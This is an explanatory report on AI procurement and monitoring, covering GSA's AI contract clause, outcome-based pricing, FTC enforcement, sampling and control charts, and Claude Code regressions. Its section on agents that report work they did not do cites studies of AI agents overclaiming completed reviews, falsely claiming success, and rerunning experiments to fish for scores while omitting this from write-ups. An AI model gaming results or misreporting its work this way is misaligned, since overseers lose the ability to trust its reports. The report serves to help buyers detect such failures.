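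The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), set detailed terms for changes and performance. Before replacing a model, the vendor had to make a reasonable effort to give agencies access to both the old and new models for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. If it identified a change that materially reduced the performance or truthfulness of outputs, it had to report the change within seven days. It also had to give 30 days' notice of a new AI supplier. Agencies could test the working system at any time with their own benchmarks, keep those benchmarks secret, and suspend the system until the vendor had dealt with any performance problems. The vendor had to pay reasonable costs of removing the system if an agency ended the contract because the vendor had breached the clause's "unbiased AI principles", which included truthfulness.

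The draft set no accuracy level, and a single clause could hardly set one for chatbots, translation tools and fraud detectors alike. An agency that wants 95% accuracy still has to write that into its own order.

The Coalition for Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, objected strongly in its *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). It argued that a vendor renting a model often does not know when the developer changes it, and so cannot give 30 days' notice. The vendor might not detect that an update had increased bias unless it tested continuously. The association also complained that agencies could judge vendors by criteria the vendors had never seen, and that the costs of removing a system might be unrelated to what the vendor had earned, because agencies decide how deeply to build the system into their work.

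GSA published a revised draft on 17 June with a new title about safeguarding data in large language models. The new draft applied only where such a model processed government data, and it exempted models built into common products such as word processors. It kept most of the performance terms. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the notice requirements had not changed and that agencies kept the right to run unannounced tests.

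The March draft required vendors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure truthfulness, while the June draft required them to ensure it outright. The same association, by then called the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, replied in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that no available model can guarantee truthful answers in all circumstances. It was right, and a duty that every vendor breaches would not help an agency tell a good system from a bad one.

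Vendors gained some protection in June. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a vendor would owe removal costs only if it failed to fix a problem after specific written notice, and the agency would have to tell the vendor enough to understand the finding. This was a sensible compromise, because an agency can explain why a system failed while keeping its test questions secret.

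Much of the remaining opposition had little to do with performance. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to matters such as the unbiased AI principles and the possible exclusion of open-source AI. The contractors' association PSC (2026) asked for narrower government ownership of data and a phased timetable.

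GSA issued the final clause at the end of September. The main performance terms changed as follows:

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a successor model | Reasonable effort, for 30 or 15 days | Reasonable efforts | Reasonable efforts, for 30 or 15 days, with an exception for models that a third party retires |
| Notice of worse performance | Within 7 days of identifying the change | Within 7 days | Within 7 days |
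| Agency's own tests | At any time; vendor must supply the tools | At any time; agency must explain an adverse finding | Kept; vendor must make best efforts to supply the tools |
| Truthfulness | Commercial efforts to ensure it | Vendor must ensure it | Reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy |
| Suspension | Until performance issues are resolved | Until performance issues are resolved | At any time |
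| Liability for removal costs | No cap | A percentage set by the contracting officer | At most 25% of the affected order |

The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, according to Robles (2026) in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*. It is a class deviation, a departure from GSA's usual purchasing regulations that applies until GSA withdraws it or adopts it through formal rulemaking. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. GSA had promised another public comment period but had not given dates for the rulemaking.

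Several of the surviving terms are weaker than they look. The seven days for reporting a decline start when the vendor identifies it, so a vendor can avoid reporting declines by not testing its system. If another company controls a model's retirement, the vendor only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor once it becomes available. In a recent example given by Zava, Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. A vendor that took the full five business days to pass this on would have left an agency 54 days to test a replacement, which is workable if the agency has its test cases ready.

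The right to test is more valuable because it depends less on what the vendor notices or chooses to report. It applies to the system as configured for government users, so an agency can check the product its staff use. But the same right also covers tests for "unsolicited ideological content". In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what the phrase meant and feared that officials could use it to reject vendors. An agency that wants to hold a vendor to an accuracy standard would do better to report its accuracy tests separately from those for ideological content.

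Zava suggests that private buyers copy the clause's structure without assuming they have GSA's bargaining power. The wholesaler probably could not impose 25% liability for removal costs on a large vendor. It has a better chance of getting access to a successor model and permission to run its own tests, since neither would burden the vendor much.

### Paying for each resolved case

A contract can make the price depend on good results instead of penalising poor ones. Some vendors of AI customer-service agents charge for each case the agent resolves. In 2025, Intercom charged $0.99 per resolution for its agent, Fin. Buyers pay nothing for a conversation that Fin hands to a person, which spares them the cost of obvious failures and gives Intercom a reason to improve the product.

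Payment then depends on the definition of "resolved", which the vendor normally writes. Intercom counted a case as resolved if the person confirmed that the answer had helped, or left after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. A person who found the answer useless and gave up therefore counted as a success, as did a person who believed a wrong answer.

In a hypothetical example, the agent handles 1,000 conversations. In 300 of them the person confirms that the problem is solved, in 350 the person leaves without saying whether it is, and in 350 the agent hands over to staff. The vendor bills $643.50 for 650 resolutions. If 140 of the people who left without saying still had their problem, the agent resolved only 510 cases, and the company paid $1.26 for each. If 100 of those 140 then phone the company, and each call costs it $6, the cost rises to $2.44 per resolved case.

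A stricter definition can remove many of the false successes. Zendesk, which also charges per automated resolution, has counted a request as resolved only if the conversation was inactive for 72 hours and a language model then judged that the agent had resolved it. If such a model wrongly passed a fifth of the 140 unresolved cases, the vendor would bill for 28 of them instead of all 140. But the vendor chooses the model and earns more when it is lenient, so the buyer should have its own staff score a random sample of the billed cases.

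The buyer also has data that the vendor may lack. It can count how many people with a "resolved" case contact it again about the same problem within a week, by any channel, and check its own records to see whether it paid a promised refund. A short survey of people who left silently would also help, although those who gave up in frustration may be less likely to answer. Some people also abandon conversations with human staff, so the buyer should apply the same definition of "resolved" to the AI system and the staff before comparing them.

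Payment per resolution can also affect how a vendor designs the agent. A vendor that earns nothing from a handover has a reason to make the button for reaching a person hard to find. The contract can require the agent to hand over whenever someone asks, and the buyer can test this with its own trial conversations. A flat price of $0.99 also makes a password reset at least as profitable as a disputed bill. A buyer whose old help page already handled most password resets would pay for results it used to get free.

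The wholesaler could use the same kind of pricing for invoices, but it should pay a fee for each correct payment rather than each completed one. It would also need a way to recover the fee when an error is found months later, such as withholding part of each month's fees until the suppliers' accounts have been reconciled.

### Performance guarantees and AI insurance

A vendor can also promise to compensate the buyer if the agent performs badly. This promise is evidence of quality even if the vendor never has to pay, because a vendor with a good agent can expect to pay much less compensation than one with a bad agent. Michael Spence (1977) and Sanford Grossman (1981) analysed this effect for product warranties.

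Suppose the vendor promises the wholesaler $30,000 if the agent makes more than 15 errors on 200 invoices. A vendor with a 95% accurate agent has a 4% chance of having to pay, so the promise costs it $1,200 on average. With a 90% accurate agent, the chance is 86% and the average cost is $25,800. If each vendor would otherwise make $20,000 on the contract, only the one with the more accurate agent can expect a profit after making the promise.

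A vendor's refusal to offer a guarantee is weaker evidence about quality, because even a vendor with a good product may not know how it will perform on the wholesaler's photographed delivery notes. The vendor may also worry that the clerks will enter purchase orders carelessly and then blame the agent. The wholesaler can reduce both worries by letting the vendor see practice invoices before it commits. Even a generous guarantee is worth little if the vendor is a start-up that may not survive the year.

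Insurance can deal with that last problem. The reinsurer Munich Re has offered cover for AI performance guarantees since 2018. It examines the vendor's model and covers the vendor's losses if the model later falls short of the guaranteed level. The buyer benefits from the insurer's examination as well as its money, since the insurer has a reason to examine the model carefully when misjudging it would lead to losses.

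Armilla, an insurance start-up, launched a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London in 2025 that covers losses from underperforming AI. Armilla's chief executive gave the example of a chatbot whose share of correct answers falls from 95% to 85%. The payout from such a policy depends heavily on the system's starting accuracy. If the invoice agent was only 91% accurate on the wholesaler's invoices from the first day, a policy that covers deterioration might pay nothing.

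Ordinary business insurance is a poor substitute because general liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage, and would rarely pay for a misdirected bank transfer. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, also introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in these policies from January 2026. Errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers financial losses from professional mistakes, matters more to the wholesaler. However, the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broad AI exclusion for it, and many such policies also exclude promises of a particular result. The wholesaler should therefore ask to see the wording of the vendor's policy, because a certificate of insurance does not show whether AI errors are covered.

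### Legal action over false claims

Regulators can act against a false performance claim even if the contract has no terms on accuracy. Under a policy the FTC published in 1984, an advertiser must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. If the advertisement mentions tests, the advertiser must have at least the evidence it says it has. A claim without adequate evidence is unlawful, so the FTC does not have to prove that the product fails.

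In September 2024 the FTC announced five AI cases under the name Operation AI Comply, and it has brought others since. Some of its cases concern products sold to businesses or public bodies. In August 2025 it sued Air AI, which sold small businesses a conversational agent and claimed the agent could replace human sales staff. The FTC alleged that Air AI made false claims about earnings and failed to honour its refund guarantees, and that some customers lost as much as $250,000.

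Texas used its own consumer-protection law against Pieces Technologies over its "severe hallucination rate". The results of this and three FTC cases show how differently buyers can fare:

| Vendor | Claim | Regulator's allegation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workado | AI-text detector over 98% accurate | About 53% accurate on non-academic AI text | Must have evidence for future claims and notify customers; no refunds ordered |
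| DoNotPay | A "robot lawyer" could replace a human one | The company never tested whether it matched a human lawyer | Paid $193,000 and had to notify past subscribers |
| Evolv | Scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless items | Scanners missed weapons in schools and flagged harmless items | Certain schools could cancel their contracts |
| Pieces | Fewer than one severe hallucination in 100,000 | The error rates were likely inaccurate | Must explain advertised metrics for five years; no penalty |

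Only the Workado case produced two accuracy figures that a buyer can compare. Texas did not publish a tested error rate for Pieces, so hospitals do not know how often its product makes a severe error. The settlement helps future buyers because Pieces must either disclose what its metrics mean and how it calculates them, or have an independent auditor substantiate them. The Evolv remedy was the most useful of the four for existing customers because it let some schools cancel contracts that typically ran for several years.

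Competitors can also sue under the Lanham Act, a US federal law, if a rival's false advertising damages their sales or reputation. They are often better equipped to sue than most customers because they have the expertise to test the product and the money for a lawsuit. However, they have to show that the advertising harmed them. In 2023 a federal court in Illinois dismissed a law firm's suit over DoNotPay's "robot lawyer" because the firm had not shown that it lost any clients or suffered other concrete harm.

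The wholesaler could not sue its vendor under the Lanham Act, because the US Supreme Court said in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014) that the Act does not protect a business that a supplier misleads into buying an inferior product. The wholesaler would have to sue for breach of contract or, if the vendor's statements were false, for misrepresentation. An entire-agreement clause can make a misrepresentation claim harder, though courts are often reluctant to let such a clause excuse deliberate fraud.

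None of this helps much if the system merely underperforms. Suppose the vendor's agent correctly paid 95% of its test invoices but pays only 91% of the wholesaler's correctly. The vendor had evidence for its claim, so the FTC would have little to object to as long as the advertisement described the test fairly. A court might find no false statement either. At 91% accuracy, a sample of 200 invoices would contain about 18 errors on average. If the contract contains the monthly service level, the wholesaler can collect its credits and leave after two misses in a row. If it signed the vendor's standard terms instead, it may have to keep paying $6,000 a month until the contract ends.

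## Finding failures that raise no alarm

The contract entitles the wholesaler to credits when the agent makes too many errors, but someone has to find the errors first. Companies usually monitor software by its uptime, speed and error codes. Suppose the agent sends $8,000 to a supplier's old bank account because it used an outdated record. The database responds in time, the bank accepts the transfer, and the dashboard counts the payment as completed.

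*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, separates operational monitoring from functionality monitoring. Operational monitoring checks that the service stays available, while functionality monitoring checks that the system still works as intended. Functionality monitoring takes more work because someone has to determine what the right payment would have been.

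### What a silent failure looks like

A silent failure is a wrong or missing result that raises no error and looks like a success. The invoice agent could produce at least five kinds:

| Silent failure | In the invoice example | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated content | The agent enters a purchase order number that does not exist | The order database |
| Omission | It pays the full invoice and ignores the credit note on page two | The original document |
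| Skipped step | It pays the right amount without checking that the goods arrived | The log of tool calls |
| False report of completion | It reports that it reconciled 40 supplier statements after opening 25 | The log, compared with the report |
| Quiet repair | A clerk corrects the same account number every week and tells nobody | The agent's draft, compared with the final payment |

A clerk can look up a purchase order number that seems odd, but nothing on the screen shows that the system ignored a credit note. *For the record*, a review of research on software that drafts clinical notes from speech, also finds that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to notice what is missing.

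Agents may also skip steps often, and a skipped step can still leave a correct payment record. For example, an agent that never checks deliveries will pay correctly until a supplier bills for goods it did not send. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) cites work by Cao and colleagues on simulated customer-service tasks, in which 27% to 78% of the runs that the benchmark scored as successes broke a required procedure.

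When users fix an AI system's errors without reporting them, the managers who decide whether to renew the contract don't see those errors. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 141 British general practitioners who use AI to write up consultations. Of these, 44% found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation, and 41% said they corrected nearly all of it. About half considered the errors insignificant or minor. A practice that counted only complaints could conclude that the software rarely made mistakes, even if its doctors regularly corrected the notes.

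### Agents that report work they did not do

An agent usually ends a task with a short report, which may be all a manager reads. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested how far such reports can be trusted. The researchers gave twelve models up to five review jobs each, such as auditing the code of a billing service, and asked them to state how they had scoped the review. Every set of files was small enough for the model to read at once. The researchers counted a file as covered if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool output.

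By that lenient standard, agents left at least one file entirely unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The agent explicitly claimed a full review in 52.8% of these incomplete runs, did not mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in 19.6%. The first two groups total 622 runs, so more than half of all runs ended in a misleading report.

The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had covered every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 76.8%, but their users at least knew to look further. Requiring agents to delegate part of the work to helper agents improved coverage but did not make them more honest when their reviews were incomplete.

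These rates come from deliberately demanding jobs, because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They are a poor estimate for an agent that handles one invoice at a time, but a better one for an agent that checks a year of supplier contracts.

Advani measured false success, in which an agent says it has completed a task but the database shows otherwise. In 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, agents falsely claimed success in 45% of their failures on airline tasks and 48% on retail tasks. False successes made up about 6% of all the conversations, which included successful ones and a third set of tasks in telecoms. The share of failures that agents falsely claimed as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

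On the telecoms tasks, only 3% of failures were false successes. In those tasks the simulated customer could check the result independently, which may have discouraged false claims or exposed them earlier in the conversation. Advani cautions that one set of tasks with this feature cannot establish the cause.

Evidence from real work is harder to turn into a rate. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions between programmers and coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which a programmer visibly objected to or corrected the agent's work. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by claiming that a test had passed. This share rose between February 2025 and April 2026, though the rise was not statistically significant within either editor-based or command-line sessions alone. The figure is a share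 of visible disputes, not of sessions, and the logs don't show when programmers fixed a problem without comment.

A report can also mislead without containing a false statement. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better way of training models. Neither came close to a recent human method. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, just as a vendor can by publishing the best of ten test runs. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. The models also wrote at length about mechanisms that had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing methods behind them.

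The wholesaler should therefore check closing reports against the log as well as the payment records. Software can do much of this checking for claims such as "I opened all 40 statements". But it took researchers who understood the work to see that Epoch's agents had rerun their experiments for no good reason.

### What to log and what to review

The contract already gives the wholesaler a log of the model version, documents, tools and approvals behind each payment. Monitoring also requires the agent's draft, its closing report and the payment actually made, filed under one case number so that the wholesaler can match them with a complaint months later. Rao and colleagues report that organisations struggle to assemble such records when parts of a system run in different places, and that logs can contain personal data that the organisation may not share.

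The wholesaler can measure quiet repairs by comparing the two versions it has on file. The usual measure for text is edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the draft into the final version. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots almost always had to edit AI-drafted replies to patients before sending them. Edit distance shows when a clerk keeps correcting the same field, but it misses every error the clerk approved and can count a change of style as a correction.

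A random sample shows the overall error rate but, as in the acceptance test, contains few of the riskiest payments. The wholesaler can check those at a higher rate and then correct for this when estimating the overall rate. Suppose clerks check all 100 bank-change invoices in a month and find 10 wrong payments, then check 150 of the other 9,900 and find 6. Each of the 150 stands for 66 invoices, so the estimated total is 10 + 6 × 66 = 406 wrong payments, or about 4.1%. Dividing the 16 errors by the 250 payments checked would give 6.4%, which is too high because bank-change invoices are overrepresented among the payments checked. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) describes a more refined version that selects cases more often when a model judge is unsure of its score and corrects for the unequal chances in the same way.

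Complaints, reversed payments and reopened cases cost almost nothing to collect, and they can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to look for. But they are biased towards errors that hurt someone who notices, such as an underpaid supplier. Surveys have a similar weakness. A participant in one of NIST's workshops said that people ignore automatic feedback requests or answer them only when they are unhappy.

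The wholesaler can also plant test cases by giving the agent invoices with known answers every week and blocking the payments. The results show within minutes whether the agent still handles familiar work. Because the cases stay the same, a sudden drop in accuracy suggests that the system has changed. However, the cases don't test how the agent handles a new supplier's layout, and the agent's results will look too good if the vendor learns which invoices are tests.

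A model judge can score every payment, but it needs the right evidence. Advani asked five models to identify false successes in transcripts of the customer-service conversations. The best AUC was 0.64 (guessing gives 0.5), and giving the models the full task specification did not help. The judges tended to accept confident closing language as proof that the task was done. When the best judge flagged a tenth of the conversations for human review, it caught 13% of the false successes. A simple classifier based on word frequencies caught 72%, but half of its flags were false alarms, and it would need labelled examples from each new kind of work.

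The judges in that test, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the strongest models available. A newer model may do better, but the wholesaler should check this by comparing the model's judgments with its clerks' decisions. The wholesaler should also give the judge the invoice, the purchase order and the payment record, but not the agent's account of what it did.

Measures of drift can give a warning before anyone has checked a payment. Drift is a change over time in the inputs or in their relation to the right answers. Suppose photographs rise from 10% to 25% of the wholesaler's invoices. One common measure, the population stability index, takes the change in each category's share, multiplies it by the logarithm of the new share divided by the old, and adds up the results:

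(0.25 − 0.10) × ln(0.25/0.10) + (0.75 − 0.90) × ln(0.75/0.90) ≈ 0.16

Banks, which use the index for credit models, often investigate values above 0.1. An investigation would be justified here, because an agent that pays 98% of PDFs and 80% of photographs correctly would fall from 96.2% to 93.5% accuracy. But the index would also rise if suppliers switched from photographs to clean PDFs, which would improve the agent's accuracy. If the wholesaler changed its approval rules while the invoices looked the same as before, the index would stay at zero even though some of the right answers had changed.

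### Working a control chart

Once a company has a weekly error rate, it has to decide which rises to act on. A control chart, which factories have used since the 1920s, plots each week's rate against a fixed alarm line. The line usually lies three standard errors ("three sigma") above the normal rate. Suppose a larger customer of the same vendor reviews 500 random payments a week and normally finds that 2% are wrong. Its alarm line is

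0.02 + 3 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 500) ≈ 0.039, or 3.9%

In practice the alarm goes off when reviewers find 20 or more errors, instead of the usual 10. How well this works depends heavily on the number of payments reviewed:

| Payments reviewed a week | Alarm line | False alarms if the rate stays at 2% | Weekly chance of an alarm at 3% | Weekly chance of an alarm at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.9% | About one a year | 6% | 14% |
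| 500 | 3.9% | About one in six years | 12% | 53% |
| 4,000 | 2.7% | About one in nine years | 90% | Almost 100% |

With 500 reviews, a doubling of the error rate sets off the alarm in about half of weeks, so the company will probably know within two weeks. A rise to 3% sets it off in only about one week in eight. If the company makes 20,000 payments a week, that rise adds 200 wrong payments a week, or about 1,600 over the eight weeks it takes, on average, for the alarm to go off.

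The wholesaler's monthly check of 200 payments comes to roughly 50 a week. If its normal error rate were also 2%, a doubling would take about seven weeks, on average, to set off the alarm, and would cause some 330 extra wrong payments in that time. Reviewing 500 a week instead would take 42 hours, a full-time job for one clerk. For a business of this size, the chart can catch large failures, but small declines will show up only when several months of figures are combined.

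Adding up several weeks helps somewhat. With 500 reviews a week, a chart of four-week totals has a 57% chance of catching a rise to 3% within the first four weeks, compared with 41% for four separate weekly checks. The company would still need the weekly chart to catch a sudden collapse without waiting a month.

The company should also measure its normal error rate over several months. If its 2% comes from a single week in which 10 of 500 payments were wrong, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 1.1% to 3.6%, and an alarm line based on that week may be far too strict or too lax.

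A limit looser than three sigma soon produces false alarms. A weekly check with a 5% chance of a false alarm will raise at least one in 93% of years, and staff who have investigated a few may stop looking. Even a three-sigma chart will eventually raise a false alarm. Merad and colleagues offer a stricter alternative called a confidence sequence, a series of limits designed to all hold at once, however many times someone checks. The company can then cap the chance of ever having a false alarm at, say, 5%.

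### When the right answer comes late or never

A control chart shows only the errors found so far. A clerk can check most payments the next day, but some duplicates come to light only when a supplier's statement arrives a month or two later. The latest weeks tend to look best because their errors have had the least time to surface. The wholesaler can correct for this by comparing payments at the same age, for example by counting reversals within 30 days of each payment, but it will then learn about a problem at least a month late.

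Rao and colleagues list missing ground truth among the main barriers to functionality monitoring. They cite research finding that correct answers for deployed systems are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". One reason is that people act on a prediction and so change the outcome that would have tested it.

Suppose the college's early warning system flags 100 students for the advisers to contact. Without help, 80 of them would fail, but the advisers save half of those 80. Only 40 of the flagged students then fail, and an administrator who compares predictions with results will conclude that the system was wrong about the other 60. The system will look less accurate the more students the advisers save. If the vendor retrained it on these results, it would rate similar students as fairly safe.

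If the college's advisers have time for only 70 of the 100 flagged students, it could learn more by choosing at random the 30 who go without help. About 24 of those 30 will fail, which puts the system's accuracy on flagged students at 80%, though with so few students the 95% interval runs from 63% to 90%. Comparing their failure rate with that of the other 70 also shows how much the advisers help. A hospital cannot ethically withhold treatment at random from patients a model flags for sepsis, so it has to rely on weaker evidence, such as a specialist's review of what each patient's condition was before treatment.

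The problem is milder when the invoice agent refuses to pay a suspected duplicate. If the supplier never complains, the invoice may have been a duplicate, or the supplier may have overlooked a small debt. The delivery records still show whether the money was owed, so a clerk can check 20 random refusals a month against them.

### Correcting many machine scores with a few human ones

Clerks can check a few hundred payments a month, and a model judge can score all 10,000 but makes mistakes. Prediction-powered inference, the method that adjusted the clerks' score in the acceptance test, combines the two. It suits monitoring even better because unchecked cases are plentiful. Its formula for the error rate is:

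estimate = clerks' rate + λ × (judge's rate on unchecked payments − judge's rate on checked payments)

Suppose clerks check 200 random payments and find 20 wrong, or 10%. The judge separately flags 28 of the same 200, or 14%, including 16 of the 20 wrong ones, and flags 12% of the other 9,800. The clerks' sample therefore seems to contain slightly more bad payments than the rest, so the 10% estimate should come down.

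With λ = 1, the whole difference counts and the estimate is 10% + (12% − 14%) = 8%. But this judge is too unreliable for full weight. The uncertainty is smallest when λ is about 0.54, which gives an estimate of 8.9%. The margin of error is ±4.2 percentage points for the clerks' sample alone, ±3.9 with λ = 1 and ±3.2 with λ = 0.54. To get a margin of ±3.2 from clerks alone, the wholesaler would have to check about 330 payments, so using the judge saves 11 hours of work a month.

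The judge can be badly biased without biasing the result, because its bias affects both of its rates equally and cancels out. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and that a well-chosen λ makes it at least as precise as the human scores alone. Merad and colleagues tested this on 568 conversations with AI assistants. Experts had rated 52.5% of them as risky, while a model judge rated 65.5% as risky. They hid all but 100 of the expert ratings, applied the correction and repeated this 1,000 times. The corrected intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should, while intervals based on the judge alone contained it far less often.

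The savings depend on how closely the judge agrees with people. In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), Divekar, an Amazon researcher, added a model's scores to 30 human ones in a test of search results. This cut the standard error by 21%, so the 30 human scores gave about as much precision as 48 would have alone. In a live system, 100 human labels, which took an expert two hours, were enough to pick the best of three versions, and a trial with customers confirmed the choice.

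The bias cancels only if the clerks check a random sample, or one in which each payment had a known chance of selection. If they check only the payments that the judge flags, they will learn nothing about the errors it misses. Rare errors are also a problem, since a sample of 200 payments that includes only two wrong ones provides too little information about errors, however good the judge is.

### How well people catch AI errors

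All these calculations treat the clerk's answer as the truth. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that gives reason to doubt this. They had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

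The researchers invented the suggestions and made them wrong more often than a hospital would tolerate, so the figures do not apply directly to practice. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that found an effect in the same direction, with wrong advice lowering accuracy below what people achieved without advice. The review also reports that people defer more to an AI system when its answer is harder to check, and that explanations do not consistently help.

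Human review can work very well in other settings. *For the record* reports that it reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. A doctor reading a note about this morning's patient can check it against what they remember the patient saying, while a radiologist has to judge an ambiguous image after seeing someone else's answer. An invoice clerk with the purchase order open on the screen also has something to check against, but a clerk who needs ten minutes to find it is in a position more like the radiologist's.

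The greatest danger in monitoring is that reviewers catch fewer errors while the agent makes more. Suppose the agent's true error rate is 3.3% and clerks catch 90% of the errors, so the chart shows 3%. A year later the error rate has risen to 5%, but the clerks have grown used to approving payments and catch only 60% of the errors. The chart still shows 3%. The wholesaler can guard against this by having a clerk work out the right payments for the monthly sample before seeing the agent's. It should also keep planting wrong payments in the ordinary review queue, as it did in the pilot.

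### What buyers monitor in practice

Rao and colleagues give the broadest view of current practice, drawing on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025 with experts from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 people from companies and universities. Participants described a shortage of trusted methods, qualified staff and money. One said it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Some organisations did not know which AI tools their employees were using, because employees also used personal accounts. The report is qualitative, so it identifies problems practitioners face but does not measure how many buyers monitor their systems or how well they do it.

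One medical pilot shows what a manageable review routine can look like. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* followed 31 physicians who used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. They reviewed 356 of the notes (4.7%) for wrongly included material, omissions, hallucinations and bias, and rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if left uncorrected. The project also tracked the percentage of text that physicians edited, using the vendor's figures.

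The wholesaler could copy the severity scale as a simple way to weight errors by their cost. The same sampling rate would take its clerks about 39 hours a month. It could reduce that time by reviewing fewer routine payments and adjusting the results to account for this. It would do better to calculate the editing figure from its own logs, because the vendor benefits from a low number.

Some workshop participants were unsure what to do once monitoring found an anomaly. The wholesaler can decide this in advance. It could plan to send every payment above $1,000 to a clerk until someone finds the cause, recheck the past month's payments of the same kind, and ask the vendor what it changed.

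## Detecting changes the vendor makes after the sale

If the wholesaler asks its vendor what changed, the vendor may truthfully answer that it changed nothing, because the agent depends on a model that another company hosts. That company can alter the service overnight while keeping the same name. It can install a new version of the model, shorten the time the model reasons before it answers, rewrite the standing instructions sent with every request, or change how much of a long task the model keeps in memory. To cut costs, it can compress the model by storing its numbers less precisely, or send some requests to a cheaper model. The vendor can also make several of these changes in its own software.

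*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists several cases from 2025. The chatbot Grok ran with altered instructions on the social network X three times, because of rogue employees or a bad update. Infrastructure faults at Anthropic degraded the answers of its Claude models for weeks, and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the degradation at first looked like normal variation.

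### The Claude Code regressions of spring 2026

A regression is a fall in performance after a change to a system. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had three in seven weeks. Users complained throughout March and April, and on 23 April Anthropic published an explanation, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

| Date | What Anthropic did | Why | What went wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
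| 4 March | Lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | Long reasoning could make the screen seem frozen | Users found the agent less intelligent | Restored the higher default on 7 April |
| 26 March | Cleared old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | To make resuming a session faster and cheaper | A bug cleared it again on every later turn | Fixed the bug on 10 April |
| 16 April | Told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in most final answers | The new Opus 4.7 model was wordy | Coding quality fell, by 3% in one evaluation | Removed the instruction on 20 April |

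Once a session had been idle for an hour, the March bug made the agent keep only its latest block of reasoning, so it went on editing with less and less memory of why it had chosen its approach. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Anthropic believes the bug also drained customers' usage allowances faster, because each request had to process text that the system would normally have stored.

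Anthropic announced the lower effort setting in a dialog inside the product, and users could switch back, but most kept the new default. One programmer wrote online that he had not noticed the change until the output got much worse, and that he lost about a day's work as a result. The problems also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, so a vendor that built its product with the kit could have passed them on to its customers. They did not affect the API, through which other companies' software calls the models directly.

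The complaints looked like random variation because each change affected different users at different times. On 30 March, for example, a programmer who had chosen high effort and always started fresh sessions would have noticed nothing, while a colleague who resumed the morning's session after a long lunch would have received confused responses from the agent.

Anthropic missed all this in its own tests. The medium setting had scored only slightly lower in internal evaluations. The memory bug passed human and automated code reviews as well as several kinds of software test. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them hid the bug in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause. The word limit had gone through several weeks of testing without a problem, and the 3%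 fall appeared only when Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations during the investigation.

Anthropic called idle sessions a corner case. In his commentary *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the programmer Willison (2026) estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones. Customers can routinely use a product in ways that the vendor's tests rarely cover.

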